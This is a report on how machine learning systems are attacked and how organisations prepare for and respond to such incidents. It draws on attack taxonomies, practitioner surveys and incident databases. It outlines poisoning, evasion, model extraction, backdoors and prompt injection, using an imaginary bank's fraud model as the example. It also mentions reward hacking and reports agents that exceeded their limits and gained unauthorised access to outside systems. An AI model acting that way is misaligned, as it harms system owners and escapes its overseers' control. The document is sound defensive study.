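# How machine learning systems fail under attack: what organisations expect and what happens instead

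## Machine learning systems, attacks and incident response

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. For a spam filter or a face recognition system, an algorithm processes a large set of past messages or photographs and stores the patterns in them as a long list of numbers, which engineers call the model. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such systems and defences against them. Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from security incidents. It is an older field that developed around ordinary computers and networks, and its practices suit machine learning poorly.

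### A fraud model, week by week

An imaginary bank uses a model to screen card payments and retrains it every Sunday night. An algorithm reads several months of transactions, each with its amount, merchant, time, country and a label of "fraud" or "genuine". It adjusts the model's numbers until the model's scores separate the two groups as well as possible. On Monday morning engineers deploy the new version, which means copying it to the servers that handle live payments. The model then does inference, which means scoring new payments. When a customer pays for petrol, the server passes the details to the model, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank declines the payment if the score exceeds 0.9. Inference doesn't change the model's numbers, which stay fixed until the following Sunday.

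The labels are less reliable than they look. A ground-truth label is the correct answer for a case, and the bank rarely has it on the day of the payment. It learns of a fraud when a cardholder disputes a charge, perhaps weeks later, and it records every undisputed payment as genuine. It never learns whether many of the payments it declined were fraudulent.

The bank retrains weekly because of drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Drift can happen without an attacker, for example when people shop differently in December. But retraining can also let an attacker contaminate the model, because many systems collect new data in use and feed them back into training, as O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems* explains. Anyone with one of the bank's cards can add a few rows to next week's training data by making purchases. In ordinary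 software, weaknesses are typically in the code, whereas in machine learning, according to AI Sweden's *Understanding AI security*, they are often in the data, the learning process or the mathematics of the model.

### Eleven attacks and six accidents

By 2019, more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared within two years, too many for engineers to follow, let alone lawyers and policymakers. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien et al., 2019), a joint work from Microsoft and Harvard, lists the known failure modes and divides them into intentional and unintentional failures. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, described by its cause and effect. In an intentional failure, an adversary sets out to make the model misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the algorithm. An unintentional failure occurs without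 an adversary, when the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

Two of the six unintentional failures concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Such a system may collect the reward in a way its designers never intended (reward hacking), or damage its surroundings while pursuing its goal (side effects). The other four are ordinary inputs that happen to fool the model, corruptions such as a tilted or noisy image, testing that leaves out realistic conditions, and changes in conditions between training and use, as with the bank's December shoppers.

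For intentional failures, the taxonomy uses three properties that security specialists have long tried to protect. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, the algorithm and the model. Integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that they can access it when they need it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out an early version, software developers and lawyers often translated the failures into familiar ones such as data theft. The researchers therefore carefully marked the differences and recorded, for each attack, whether the attacker breaks an access rule in the ordinary technical sense.

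| Attack | What the attacker does | Property harmed | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion attack) | Alters an input so that the trained model gives the answer the attacker wants | Integrity | No |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data from which the model learns | Integrity | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features or training data through careful queries | Confidentiality | No |
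| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
| Model stealing (model extraction) | Copies the model's function by sending queries and recording the answers | Confidentiality | No |
| Reprogramming | Uses crafted queries to turn the model to a different task | Integrity, availability | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Carries an evasion attack into the physical world, for example with patterned glasses that defeat face recognition | Integrity | No |
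| Malicious provider | Queries a customer's model to recover the customer's training data | Confidentiality | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a ready-made model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
| Backdoor | Hides behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary flaw, such as a buffer overflow, in code on which the system depends | All three | Yes |

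The table gives "integrity" for the supply-chain attack because the harm is tampering. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection that then held 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Publishers could list a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could check that nobody had altered it. Twenty-two of the linked listings had no hash. A matching hash does not rule out a backdoor, since an attacker who publishes a backdoored model can publish a valid hash with it.

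Seven of the eleven attacks break no access rule. A criminal who wants to get past the bank's model can do most of the work by making card payments. He can vary the amount and the merchant until a payment goes through (evasion), or make odd purchases from his own accounts and leave them undisputed, so that the model learns to treat the pattern as genuine when it is next trained (poisoning). If he can submit enough payments and record which ones the bank approves, he can try to build a copy of the model (extraction). Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) point out, in the table that Microsoft's responders use to rank such threats, that an extracted copy lets the attacker develop new evasions entirely offline.

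These attacks can take little effort, at least in the laboratory. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that recovered a commercial service's credit-risk model with 1,150 queries in less than about ten minutes. They cite another on a model that sets doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant, in which corrupting 8% of the training data changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. In such cases the attacker looks like a customer. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn engineers at Microsoft, in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, that many attacks begin with legitimate access to the interface through which programs query a model.

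The "No" in the last column concerns only technical permissions, and Siva Kumar and colleagues word it cautiously, saying it "feels like" the attacker is not misusing the system. A thief who gets a stolen card past the model still commits fraud, even without any unauthorised access. The "Yes" is also less certain in some cases. For a malicious provider or a backdoor, it depends on a trusted party abusing its position, and the taxonomy acknowledges that the contract between the two sides may mean there was no breach of access. Only the software exploit is a conventional case of hacking.

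The property column also describes evasion attacks poorly. They modify nothing in the system, so by the taxonomy's own definition they leave the model's integrity intact and affect only its answers. Availability appears in only two rows, which is a slight undercount, because an attacker can also poison a model so thoroughly that it becomes useless. The taxonomy compares this to a denial of service but classifies it under integrity. Still, most of these attacks leave the service running.

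A list from 2019 also has gaps. It has no row of its own for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its operator or user had given them. Prompt injection resembles poisoning, but it happens during inference and leaves the training data clean. AI agents are especially exposed to it. An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and often a stored memory. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recounts how Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations published a matrix of attacks on machine learning in 2020, which has since grown into the catalogue known as MITRE ATLAS, and how a separate taxonomy for AI agents followed.

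### Security incidents and safety incidents

An attacked organisation has to decide whether the attack amounts to an incident, so the definition it uses matters. Many American organisations follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition from a federal statute of 2014. Under that definition, an event is a cybersecurity incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of a computer system without legal authority, or is about to do so. An event also counts if it breaks the law or the rules that an organisation has set for security and acceptable use, or if such a breach is imminent.

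The inclusion of an organisation's own rules is important for machine learning. Suppose the bank's card terms forbid customers to probe the fraud screen. A customer who does so causes an incident even if every access control works. If the bank has no such rule, and the customer probes the screen by making odd purchases with his own money, the bank has to argue that he jeopardised the integrity of its system, which is harder to show.

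*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the system. A safety incident is therefore one in which the system harms others, whereas in a security incident the system is the target. The OECD defines an AI incident as any event involving an AI system in which harm occurred, so its definition covers both kinds.

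One event can be both a security incident and a safety incident. If a criminal poisons the bank's model and the model then declines honest customers' cards, the bank has suffered a security incident and its customers a safety incident. Pustozerova and colleagues also mention recent cases at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. This is a break-in for the owners of those systems, but a safety failure for the developers, whose own systems did the harm. A plan that covers only attacks on the organisation would not help the developers.

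### The response cycle and its 2025 revision

From August 2012 until 2025, NIST's guide described incident response as a circle of four phases.

1. Preparation. The organisation writes a plan, decides who may shut down which system, keeps logs and backups, and rehearses.
2. Detection and analysis. A person or a tool notices a sign of trouble, and incident handlers verify that an incident has occurred and judge its extent.
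3. Containment, eradication and recovery. The handlers stop the harm from spreading, remove its cause and restore normal service.
4. Post-incident activity, or review. The team works out what went wrong and feeds the lessons back into preparation.

Nelson and colleagues replaced this circular model in Revision 3, which NIST published in April 2025. They explain that it suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually finish handling one in a day or two. Incidents now happen often, and recovery frequently takes weeks or months.

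Revision 3 therefore arranges the work under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing risk management, which supports the response but no longer counts as part of it. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons can be added to a category for improvement at any time, so a team doesn't have to wait until recovery ends to share what it has learned. The old phases map onto the new functions fairly easily, and organisations can still use whichever model suits them.

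A less visible change, which may matter more to anyone who runs a model, is that Revision 3 drops most of the detailed instructions for carrying out a response. The stated reason is that the details change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for a single fixed document. Organisations have to find or write those steps themselves.

### What ransomware on one computer takes for granted

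Ransomware is malicious software that locks files and demands payment for their release. Nelson and colleagues include it among their examples of incidents, and an infection on a single office computer shows the incident response cycle in an easy case. An employee in accounts opens an attachment, and twenty minutes later her files will not open and a ransom note fills the screen. The note serves as the alert, which the attacker has to provide in order to collect the money. A technician unplugs the network cable, and because the malware has reached only this machine, the harm stops there. Investigators find that the attachment exploited a known defect in the office software, which is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE) and has a patch from the vendor. They wipe the disk, restore Friday's backup and install the patch on every computer in the building, so that the same attachment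 cannot exploit that defect again.

Responders have none of these aids when the bank's model is poisoned. The model keeps returning scores, and a wrong score looks like any other. Marshall and colleagues ask every design team how it would know that outputs were wrong if no errors appeared. There is no infected machine to disconnect, because the servers run exactly the version that the engineers installed. Investigators who search the code for a defect may find that the algorithm correctly learned the patterns in its training data. No vendor has a patch for that, and if the bank retrains the model on the same transactions next Sunday, it will probably learn the same patterns again.

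The comparison makes ordinary security incidents look easier to handle than they are. In another of Nelson and colleagues' examples, criminals trick people into giving up their account details and use the accounts for financial fraud. The login looks valid, and there may be no software to patch. Responders have long dealt with incidents that lack an alert or a defect. With a poisoned model, they may have no alert, infected machine, defect or patch, all in the same incident. They will probably also be working outside their own field, because security engineers and data scientists typically do not have the same skills, as Marshall and colleagues observe.

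## What organisations expect to happen

Most evidence about what organisations expect to happen in an attack on a model comes from interviews and surveys in which practitioners describe their worries, tools and plans. The academic studies mostly cover models that classify or forecast. Industry polls from 2026 also cover the AI tools that staff use for writing and routine work.

### Trust in libraries and providers

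For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Ten organisations worked in cybersecurity, and others in fields such as healthcare, government and banking. All had fairly mature machine learning projects and knew the standard process for building security into ordinary software, so one would expect them to be better prepared than most.

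All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important to the business, but they focused on familiar threats. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main dangers and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance.

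The paper's counts do not always agree. According to its introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, but that count probably includes the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Leaving them out changes the share only from 89% to 88%. Each organisation could name only one attack as the one that would hurt it most, yet the table of answers adds up to 29, as does the table of organisations by sector. One extra answer would not change the top of the ranking, where poisoning has ten votes and model extraction six. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abusive messages in 2016.

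Many of the security analysts believed that the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, common libraries for building models, were inherently secure against manipulation and had already withstood such attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that analysts used to ordinary software assume a library from Google or Facebook has been thoroughly tested for security. The analysts may be right about the testing, but secure code does not protect a model from poisoned data.

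Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as a service from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. This expectation is better founded, because a provider that runs the model can at least watch the queries, but it may not know which answers are wrong for a particular customer or what the customer does with them. The paper's eight authors all worked at Microsoft, which sells such services and so has a stake in how customers and providers divide responsibility.

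None of the organisations chose a supply-chain attack or a flaw in the underlying software as its worst threat, although 26 of the 28 built their models with someone else's framework or service. Each could pick only one attack, so they may still have worried about their suppliers, but the result is consistent with the trust the analysts expressed.

The respondents also did not know what an attack would do to their systems. One engineer accepted that any system can be fooled but wanted to know how it might fail: "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" People responding to an attack need to know this before they can decide how drastically to act. The bank can leave its model running while it investigates if the worst outcome is a few extra fraudulent payments, but not if the model might start declining every card in a country.

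### How likely an attack seems

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners using an anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions. The researchers recruited many of them through direct messages in online machine learning communities, and did not pay them. The respondents' organisations were in at least 26 countries, mostly in Europe and the United States. Of the 139 respondents, 35 were academics without industry experience.

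Only 17.2% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that someone would attack their AI systems within the next 12 months, while 49.6% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. About as many, 17.3%, said that someone had already got around one of their systems, although few of them described a clear attack on a model.

The low estimates may be right for some organisations. Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 answers). They also cited the nature of their application (9) and doubts about whether anyone would bother (8). One respondent's organisation trained its models on data from its own clinical studies, which an outsider would struggle to corrupt. The bank could not make the same argument, because its customers produce its training data every time they pay for something.

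Other respondents misunderstood evasion. Five who dismissed it talked about training data, which an evasion attack does not alter. Another relied on access controls, logging and encryption to keep attackers from altering the data. Those measures can stop an intruder, but not an evasion attack by a customer who is entitled to submit inputs.

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents for their most pressing security challenges with AI before mentioning any particular attack. They counted 52 mentions of data problems, such as leaks and the handling of sensitive records, 35 of ordinary security problems, and 21 of attacks on machine learning. The researchers could not confirm that practitioners still saw attacks on machine learning as futuristic, but respondents were clearly more worried about older kinds of threat.

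Six respondents who considered evasion, or fooling a model, highly relevant said it was not a security issue, and one suggested that it might be a case of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely. An organisation that thinks this way may report a successful attack to its data scientists as a quality problem, and its incident responders may never hear of it.

The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about the real attacks on the list, and their organisations had more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether knowledge leads to concern or concern leads people to learn more. Organisations also had more measures if someone had already got around their systems, if they expected an attack, or if they had used machine learning for longer. An organisation's size made no significant difference.

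People who build models may worry less about attacks on them than people who work in security, a small study suggests. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (February 2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on models correlated with a background in security but not significantly with a background in machine learning. The evidence is thin, because one of the two tests for a machine learning background gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a survey of so few people could easily miss a real link. In the larger sample of Grosse and colleagues, people who knew more about machine learning were more concerned about evasion and membership inference, though not about the other attacks. Five of the 12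 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in their own machine learning projects, and two thought that basic security hygiene would prevent attacks.

The academic half of the study consisted of 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They tried two capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players manipulate a deliberately weak system until it reveals a hidden string. In the harder one, they poisoned a fictional bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie. Nearly all had played such games before, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning from them, while nine had learned about attacks on websites. The professionals and the students answered largely different questions, so Kakkad and colleagues cannot tell whether industry or academia is better prepared.

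### Why known defences go unused

Researchers have published many defences against these attacks, but few reach working systems. To find out why, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, 2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Just one had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored their models for attacks.

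Nobody had required them to learn about attacks on machine learning models. Their employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing, and the clients who set their requirements seldom knew about such attacks either. The clearest exception was someone at a defence contractor who saw these attacks regularly but had to convince the company's data suppliers that they were real.

Several participants misjudged their own exposure to attack. One, whose company let outsiders query its models through an interface, believed an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to alter an input. But anyone who can query a model can try to fool it. Another participant, who built models for a bank, felt protected because the security team was the first line of defence. A client with permission to query those models could extract data from them without having to get past that team.

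The participants' tests would not have corrected these mistakes. Participants measured accuracy or asked colleagues to try strange inputs, and one promised a treat to anyone who could break the model. These tests are good for finding errors that a careless user might trigger, but Mink and colleagues consider them unlikely to reveal a weakness that an attacker finds by calculating which small changes will mislead the model most.

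Some participants, when asked who was responsible for protecting the models, named the IT department, a web developer or the owner of the company. The participant at the bank had never worked on a project with the security team. This separation makes poisoning particularly hard to deal with, because the attack happens while one team collects the data and the damage appears in a model that another team runs.

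Cost was another obstacle. The participant in defence estimated that adequate protection would cost millions of dollars a year because it would require three or four very expensive specialists. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant thought clients would accept this if an attack could make the whole project collapse, while another said a bank would refuse because lower accuracy would lose it money.

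This reluctance is partly reasonable. As Mink and colleagues acknowledge, many published defences fail once an attacker takes them into account, and those with a mathematical guarantee tend to reduce accuracy or add complexity. An engineer could decide against a defence for these reasons, but most of the participants were not weighing these drawbacks. Many said they would use a ready-made defence from a software library or cloud provider if they could find one. None knew of any, although in 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed three open-source toolkits for testing models against attacks.

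The researchers recruited nearly all the participants through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and most were young men. The interviews were meant to uncover reasons rather than measure how common they are, so "none of 21" is not an estimate of the rate across the industry.

### Halting, investigating and rehearsing in 2026

The most recent figures come from two surveys by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and related fields. Its AI Pulse Poll covered more than 3,400 people worldwide, including auditors, privacy specialists and security staff. Its State of Cybersecurity survey covered more than 1,800 security professionals.

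| Finding | Share | Survey and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | 56% | AI Pulse Poll, worldwide, over 3,400 |
| Have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and test it regularly | 12% | AI Pulse Poll, worldwide, over 3,400 |
| Are highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators | 43% | AI Pulse Poll, worldwide, over 3,400 |
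| Have run no AI-related incident exercises | 64% | State of Cybersecurity, worldwide, over 1,800 |
| Have run no AI-related incident exercises | 71% | State of Cybersecurity, Europe, 494 |
| Have run no AI-related incident exercises | 49% | State of Cybersecurity, India, 147 |

In the March preview of the Pulse Poll, 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer (ISACA, 2026). When asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of IT or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% did not know. In the full results, 39% did not know whether they had a documented shutdown process (ISACA, 2026). ISACA (2026) reported in a later summary that 12% have one and test it regularly.

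The 71% figure is for European respondents and comes from an ISACA press release, *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026). Some reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's (2026), present it as a figure for organisations in general. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) gives both the European and worldwide results, with 64% for the whole sample. Worldwide, 8% run such exercises regularly and 17% include AI incidents in broader cyber exercises.

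India looks considerably better than Europe. The New Indian Express (2026) reports that 49% of Indian respondents had run no AI exercises and 21% ran them regularly. Even a random sample of 147 people would have a margin of error of about eight points, but that is too small to explain the 22-point gap between India and Europe, so no single percentage describes organisations everywhere.

These exercises also cover more than attacks on models. According to Hinton, 24% of them include the exposure of sensitive data through AI systems, 23% include phishing, fraud or social engineering that uses AI, and 21% include misuse of generative AI by employees or insiders. In AI phishing, a criminal uses AI to write a convincing message to a person, and the organisation's own models may not be involved. Data exposure could involve an attack on a model, but it could also involve an employee pasting a client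 list into a chatbot. Some organisations that have run an "AI exercise" have therefore probably never practised for a poisoned or manipulated model, so the share that has never done so is probably higher than 64%.

The Pulse Poll's question about halting a system is more relevant because it concerns the AI system itself. But respondents may have had very different systems in mind. Their most common uses of AI were increasing productivity and creating written content, each named by 62%. An organisation can probably block a writing assistant in minutes. Stopping a model that approves card payments takes longer, because the bank first needs another way to approve them.

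Hinton also cites a survey of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers for Cohesity, a company that sells data backup and recovery, in which 39% said that their response and recovery plans comprehensively cover attacks on AI systems. That is higher than ISACA's 8% or 12%, but the samples and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a written plan is clearly much easier to produce than a tested one. Insurers ask applicants about response plans and exercises, but they may not notice the difference, because a company can truthfully say that it has a tested plan without ever having rehearsed an AI incident.

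### The limits of self-reports

A poll records what people believe about their organisation. An auditor who doesn't know how quickly engineers could stop a model may work at a company whose engineers practise this every month. The 56% may therefore overstate how many organisations would be slow to act, although uncertainty among staff would delay a response. ISACA's press releases also sometimes describe shares of respondents as shares of organisations, which would be accurate only if each respondent came from a different organisation.

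Confident answers may be untested. A respondent who expects to halt a system within an hour may never have tried, and a timed shutdown would be better evidence than any questionnaire. Likewise, the 43% who are highly confident that they could investigate and explain a serious incident have not shown that they can. ISACA surveyed 681 people for the European part of the Pulse Poll in February 2026. According to ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* (2026), about a third could not say whether they had suffered an AI-powered attack. That question was about attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI systems, but the result shows how often people lack the information they would need to answer confidently.

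Grosse and colleagues tested their respondents by adding a made-up attack to the list. In this attack, altered training data would delete a model that nobody had trained yet. Some participants reported high concern about it, so some people will evidently worry about an attack just because it sounds technical. But as a group, the participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so their answers have some value.

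Survey results also depend on who takes part. Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues approached declined after seeing the questionnaire, because they knew too little, had never encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. Surveys that miss such people will tend to overstate awareness. Commercial interests may have the opposite effect. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and advertises them in the same press releases that report the gaps in readiness.

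### Five expectations

The researchers asked mainly about tools, worries and procedures, and much less about how an attack would unfold. Respondents stated some of their expectations outright, and others are inferred from what they had prepared. The five expectations below are a composite, so a given organisation may hold only some of them.

Organisations expect the supplier to have secured the model. Respondents said so directly, though the clearest statements date from 2020, when many analysts trusted the popular libraries and at least one customer left robustness to its service provider. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed were more inclined to rely on their own company's security team, but they too assumed that someone else had dealt with the problem.

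Organisations seem to expect an attack to trigger an alarm, judging by how they watch their models. None of Mink and colleagues' participants looked for attacks, and some waited for clients to report errors. In the Pulse Poll, 11% of respondents said that people intervene in AI decisions only when something alerts them to a potential problem, which makes sense only if the alert arrives. But the lack of monitoring may also reflect the fact that many practitioners thought an attack unlikely, and they may have had no view about how they would notice one.

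A minority of respondents seem to expect that the cause of an incident can be found. Of those surveyed, 43% had high confidence in their ability to investigate and explain an incident, and 27% had little or no confidence. Siva Kumar and colleagues were doubtful in 2020 and left open even the question of which records investigators should collect.

Organisations expect to be able to switch the system off. In the Pulse Poll, 39% of respondents expressed this expectation by estimating whether a shutdown would take less or more than an hour. The 56% who did not know may expect a shutdown to be easy, or may never have considered it. Microsoft could suspend Tay because nobody depended on a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Siva Kumar and colleagues warn that suspension may not be possible for every system, especially when the model runs on devices outside the company's data centres.

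Organisations may expect a patch to fix a model that has been attacked. This inference has the weakest support, because no respondent is reported as saying so. It rests partly on the 17% of organisations that handle AI incidents within their general cyber exercises, where responders normally expect to remove a defect and install a fix. Practitioners also told Mink and colleagues that they would look for a protective software package or a cloud function, but they were talking about preventing attacks and may have had no plan for repairing a model afterwards. Siva Kumar and colleagues found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model, and no clear way to check that the patched version would work as well as the old one and resist the same attack.

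## Which attacks have been recorded

Almost half of the 139 practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed in 2022 thought it unlikely that anyone would attack their AI systems within a year. Few public records describe an attacker who carefully manipulated a model, which seems to support this view, but an attack usually gets into these records only if someone noticed it and was willing to talk about it.

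### Thirty-two incidents

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier and newly collected reports. They analysed what the attackers targeted and wanted, what caused the incidents and what could mitigate them. Many incidents stemmed from failures to follow established security or privacy practices. Access control may help somewhat against direct attacks on the AI, but the researchers found little scientific work on what good practice would be.

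Thirty-two cases show that such incidents happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many organisations they were drawn from. Published reports also tend to leave out what the company does and how it uses AI, so the attacker's motive is often unclear. If the imaginary bank's fraud team read that someone had fooled an unnamed company's model, it could not tell whether the same method would work on card payments.

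### What the databases count

Other collections are far larger. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compare nine of them in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* and have updated the entry counts to July 2026.

| Database | Run by | Entries | What it admits | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Government | Over 16,600 | Ethical failures, security, AI security, offensive uses of AI | Media, research papers |
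| Huntr | Industry | Over 2,300 | Security | Registered users |
| AIRD | Industry | Over 2,000 | AI security | Registered users |
| AVID | Non-profit | Over 1,500 | Ethical failures, security, AI security, offensive uses of AI | Media, research papers |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | Over 1,500 | Ethical failures, security, AI security, offensive uses of AI | Media, research papers |
| Deepfake DB | Academia | 200 | Offensive uses of AI | Media |
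| LVEs | Academia | 136 | Ethical failures, security, AI security, offensive uses of AI | Media, research papers, registered users |
| Grosse and colleagues (2024) | Academia | 32 | Ethical failures, security, AI security | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | Government | 31 | Ethical failures, security, AI security, offensive uses of AI | Media, research papers |

Adding these numbers together would be meaningless, because the same event can appear in several databases and many entries involve no attack on a model. The OECD monitor, for example, can include cases where a chatbot gives biased answers or a criminal uses AI to fake a voice.

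The databases also have different conditions for entry. The OECD defines an AI incident by harm. For an AI *security* incident, Bieringer and colleagues require both harm and an effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights (including intellectual property), property, communities or the environment. They define integrity as accuracy and completeness, following an international standard. This definition covers evasion attacks better than the 2019 taxonomy did, because a successful evasion attack makes a model's answers inaccurate.

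A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. It can lead to many incidents, and a single incident can involve several vulnerabilities. Huntr's 2,300 entries therefore indicate how many flaws people have found and reported, but are little guide to how many attacks have happened. The same is true of the AI agent vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue, such as EchoLeak. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider such events valuable for learning.

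If a researcher discovers that the bank's model approves almost any payment made at a petrol station, the researcher has found a vulnerability. If a criminal poisons the training data and an engineer catches it before the new version goes live, the bank has had a near miss. NIST's definition would probably count this as an incident, but a definition based on harm would not. If nobody catches the poisoning and customers lose money, the attack meets every definition, provided that someone works out what happened.

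### Counts of agent incidents

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database and linked 320 of them to 47 AI vendors. By July 2026 the database had more than 1,500 entries, an increase of about a third. The two counts may treat duplicates differently, and neither separates attacks from accidents.

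Pustozerova and colleagues plotted incidents from the OECD monitor using labels from a separate 2026 list of agent and security incidents. A large fraction of the incidents involved language models or agents. A significant fraction of those were security incidents, in which attackers exploited catalogued vulnerabilities or tampered with the models or agents. The number of agent incidents is increasing, though wider use and more press coverage may explain part of the increase. The results also depend on how incidents are labelled. When Bieringer and colleagues tested their own scheme for describing incidents, different people identified similar topics, but automatic tagging with a model such as ChatGPT was of limited use.

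### How attackers fool a working detector

Many evasion attacks in academic papers use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would shift a model's output. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate the gradient and make the changes that shift the output most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database for real attacks that used gradients and found no evidence of any.

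*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a cybersecurity company's commercial product, which detects phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages.

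These tricks still count as evasion if the phisher chose them to get past the detector. The study is therefore evidence that attackers seldom optimise their attacks mathematically, but it doesn't show that they avoid attacking models.

The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, so the experts would never have seen a page that an attacker had adjusted until the detector confidently classified it as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients after all, although they write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for research on how to recognise the traces this would leave.

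The paper's second case study suggests one reason attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different messages to see which get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system also takes time to act, so a spammer may not know which message gave him away, or even that a model was involved. One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, so the account draws on inside knowledge but isn't independent.

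The third case was a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. A criminal who wants to save time might well prefer the third-place team's approach, but academic papers rarely measure the attacker's time. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

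Many laboratory attacks also need more access than an outsider can get. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their data and models. All six attacks it considered were possible in some organisations, but research often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries, than the practitioners' systems allowed. Organisations generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or allowed neither. Limited access may partly explain why so few incidents are on record, but it does not make the exposed systems safe, because some attacks need little access.

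### Phishing, stolen passwords and compromised packages

Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software to attacks optimised against a model, which nobody has yet used on a large scale. They cite the work of Apruzzese and colleagues and the 32-incident collection for this, so their conclusion adds no independent evidence. But it fits what is known about the economics of crime, since a password opens many systems while an optimised input may fool only one model.

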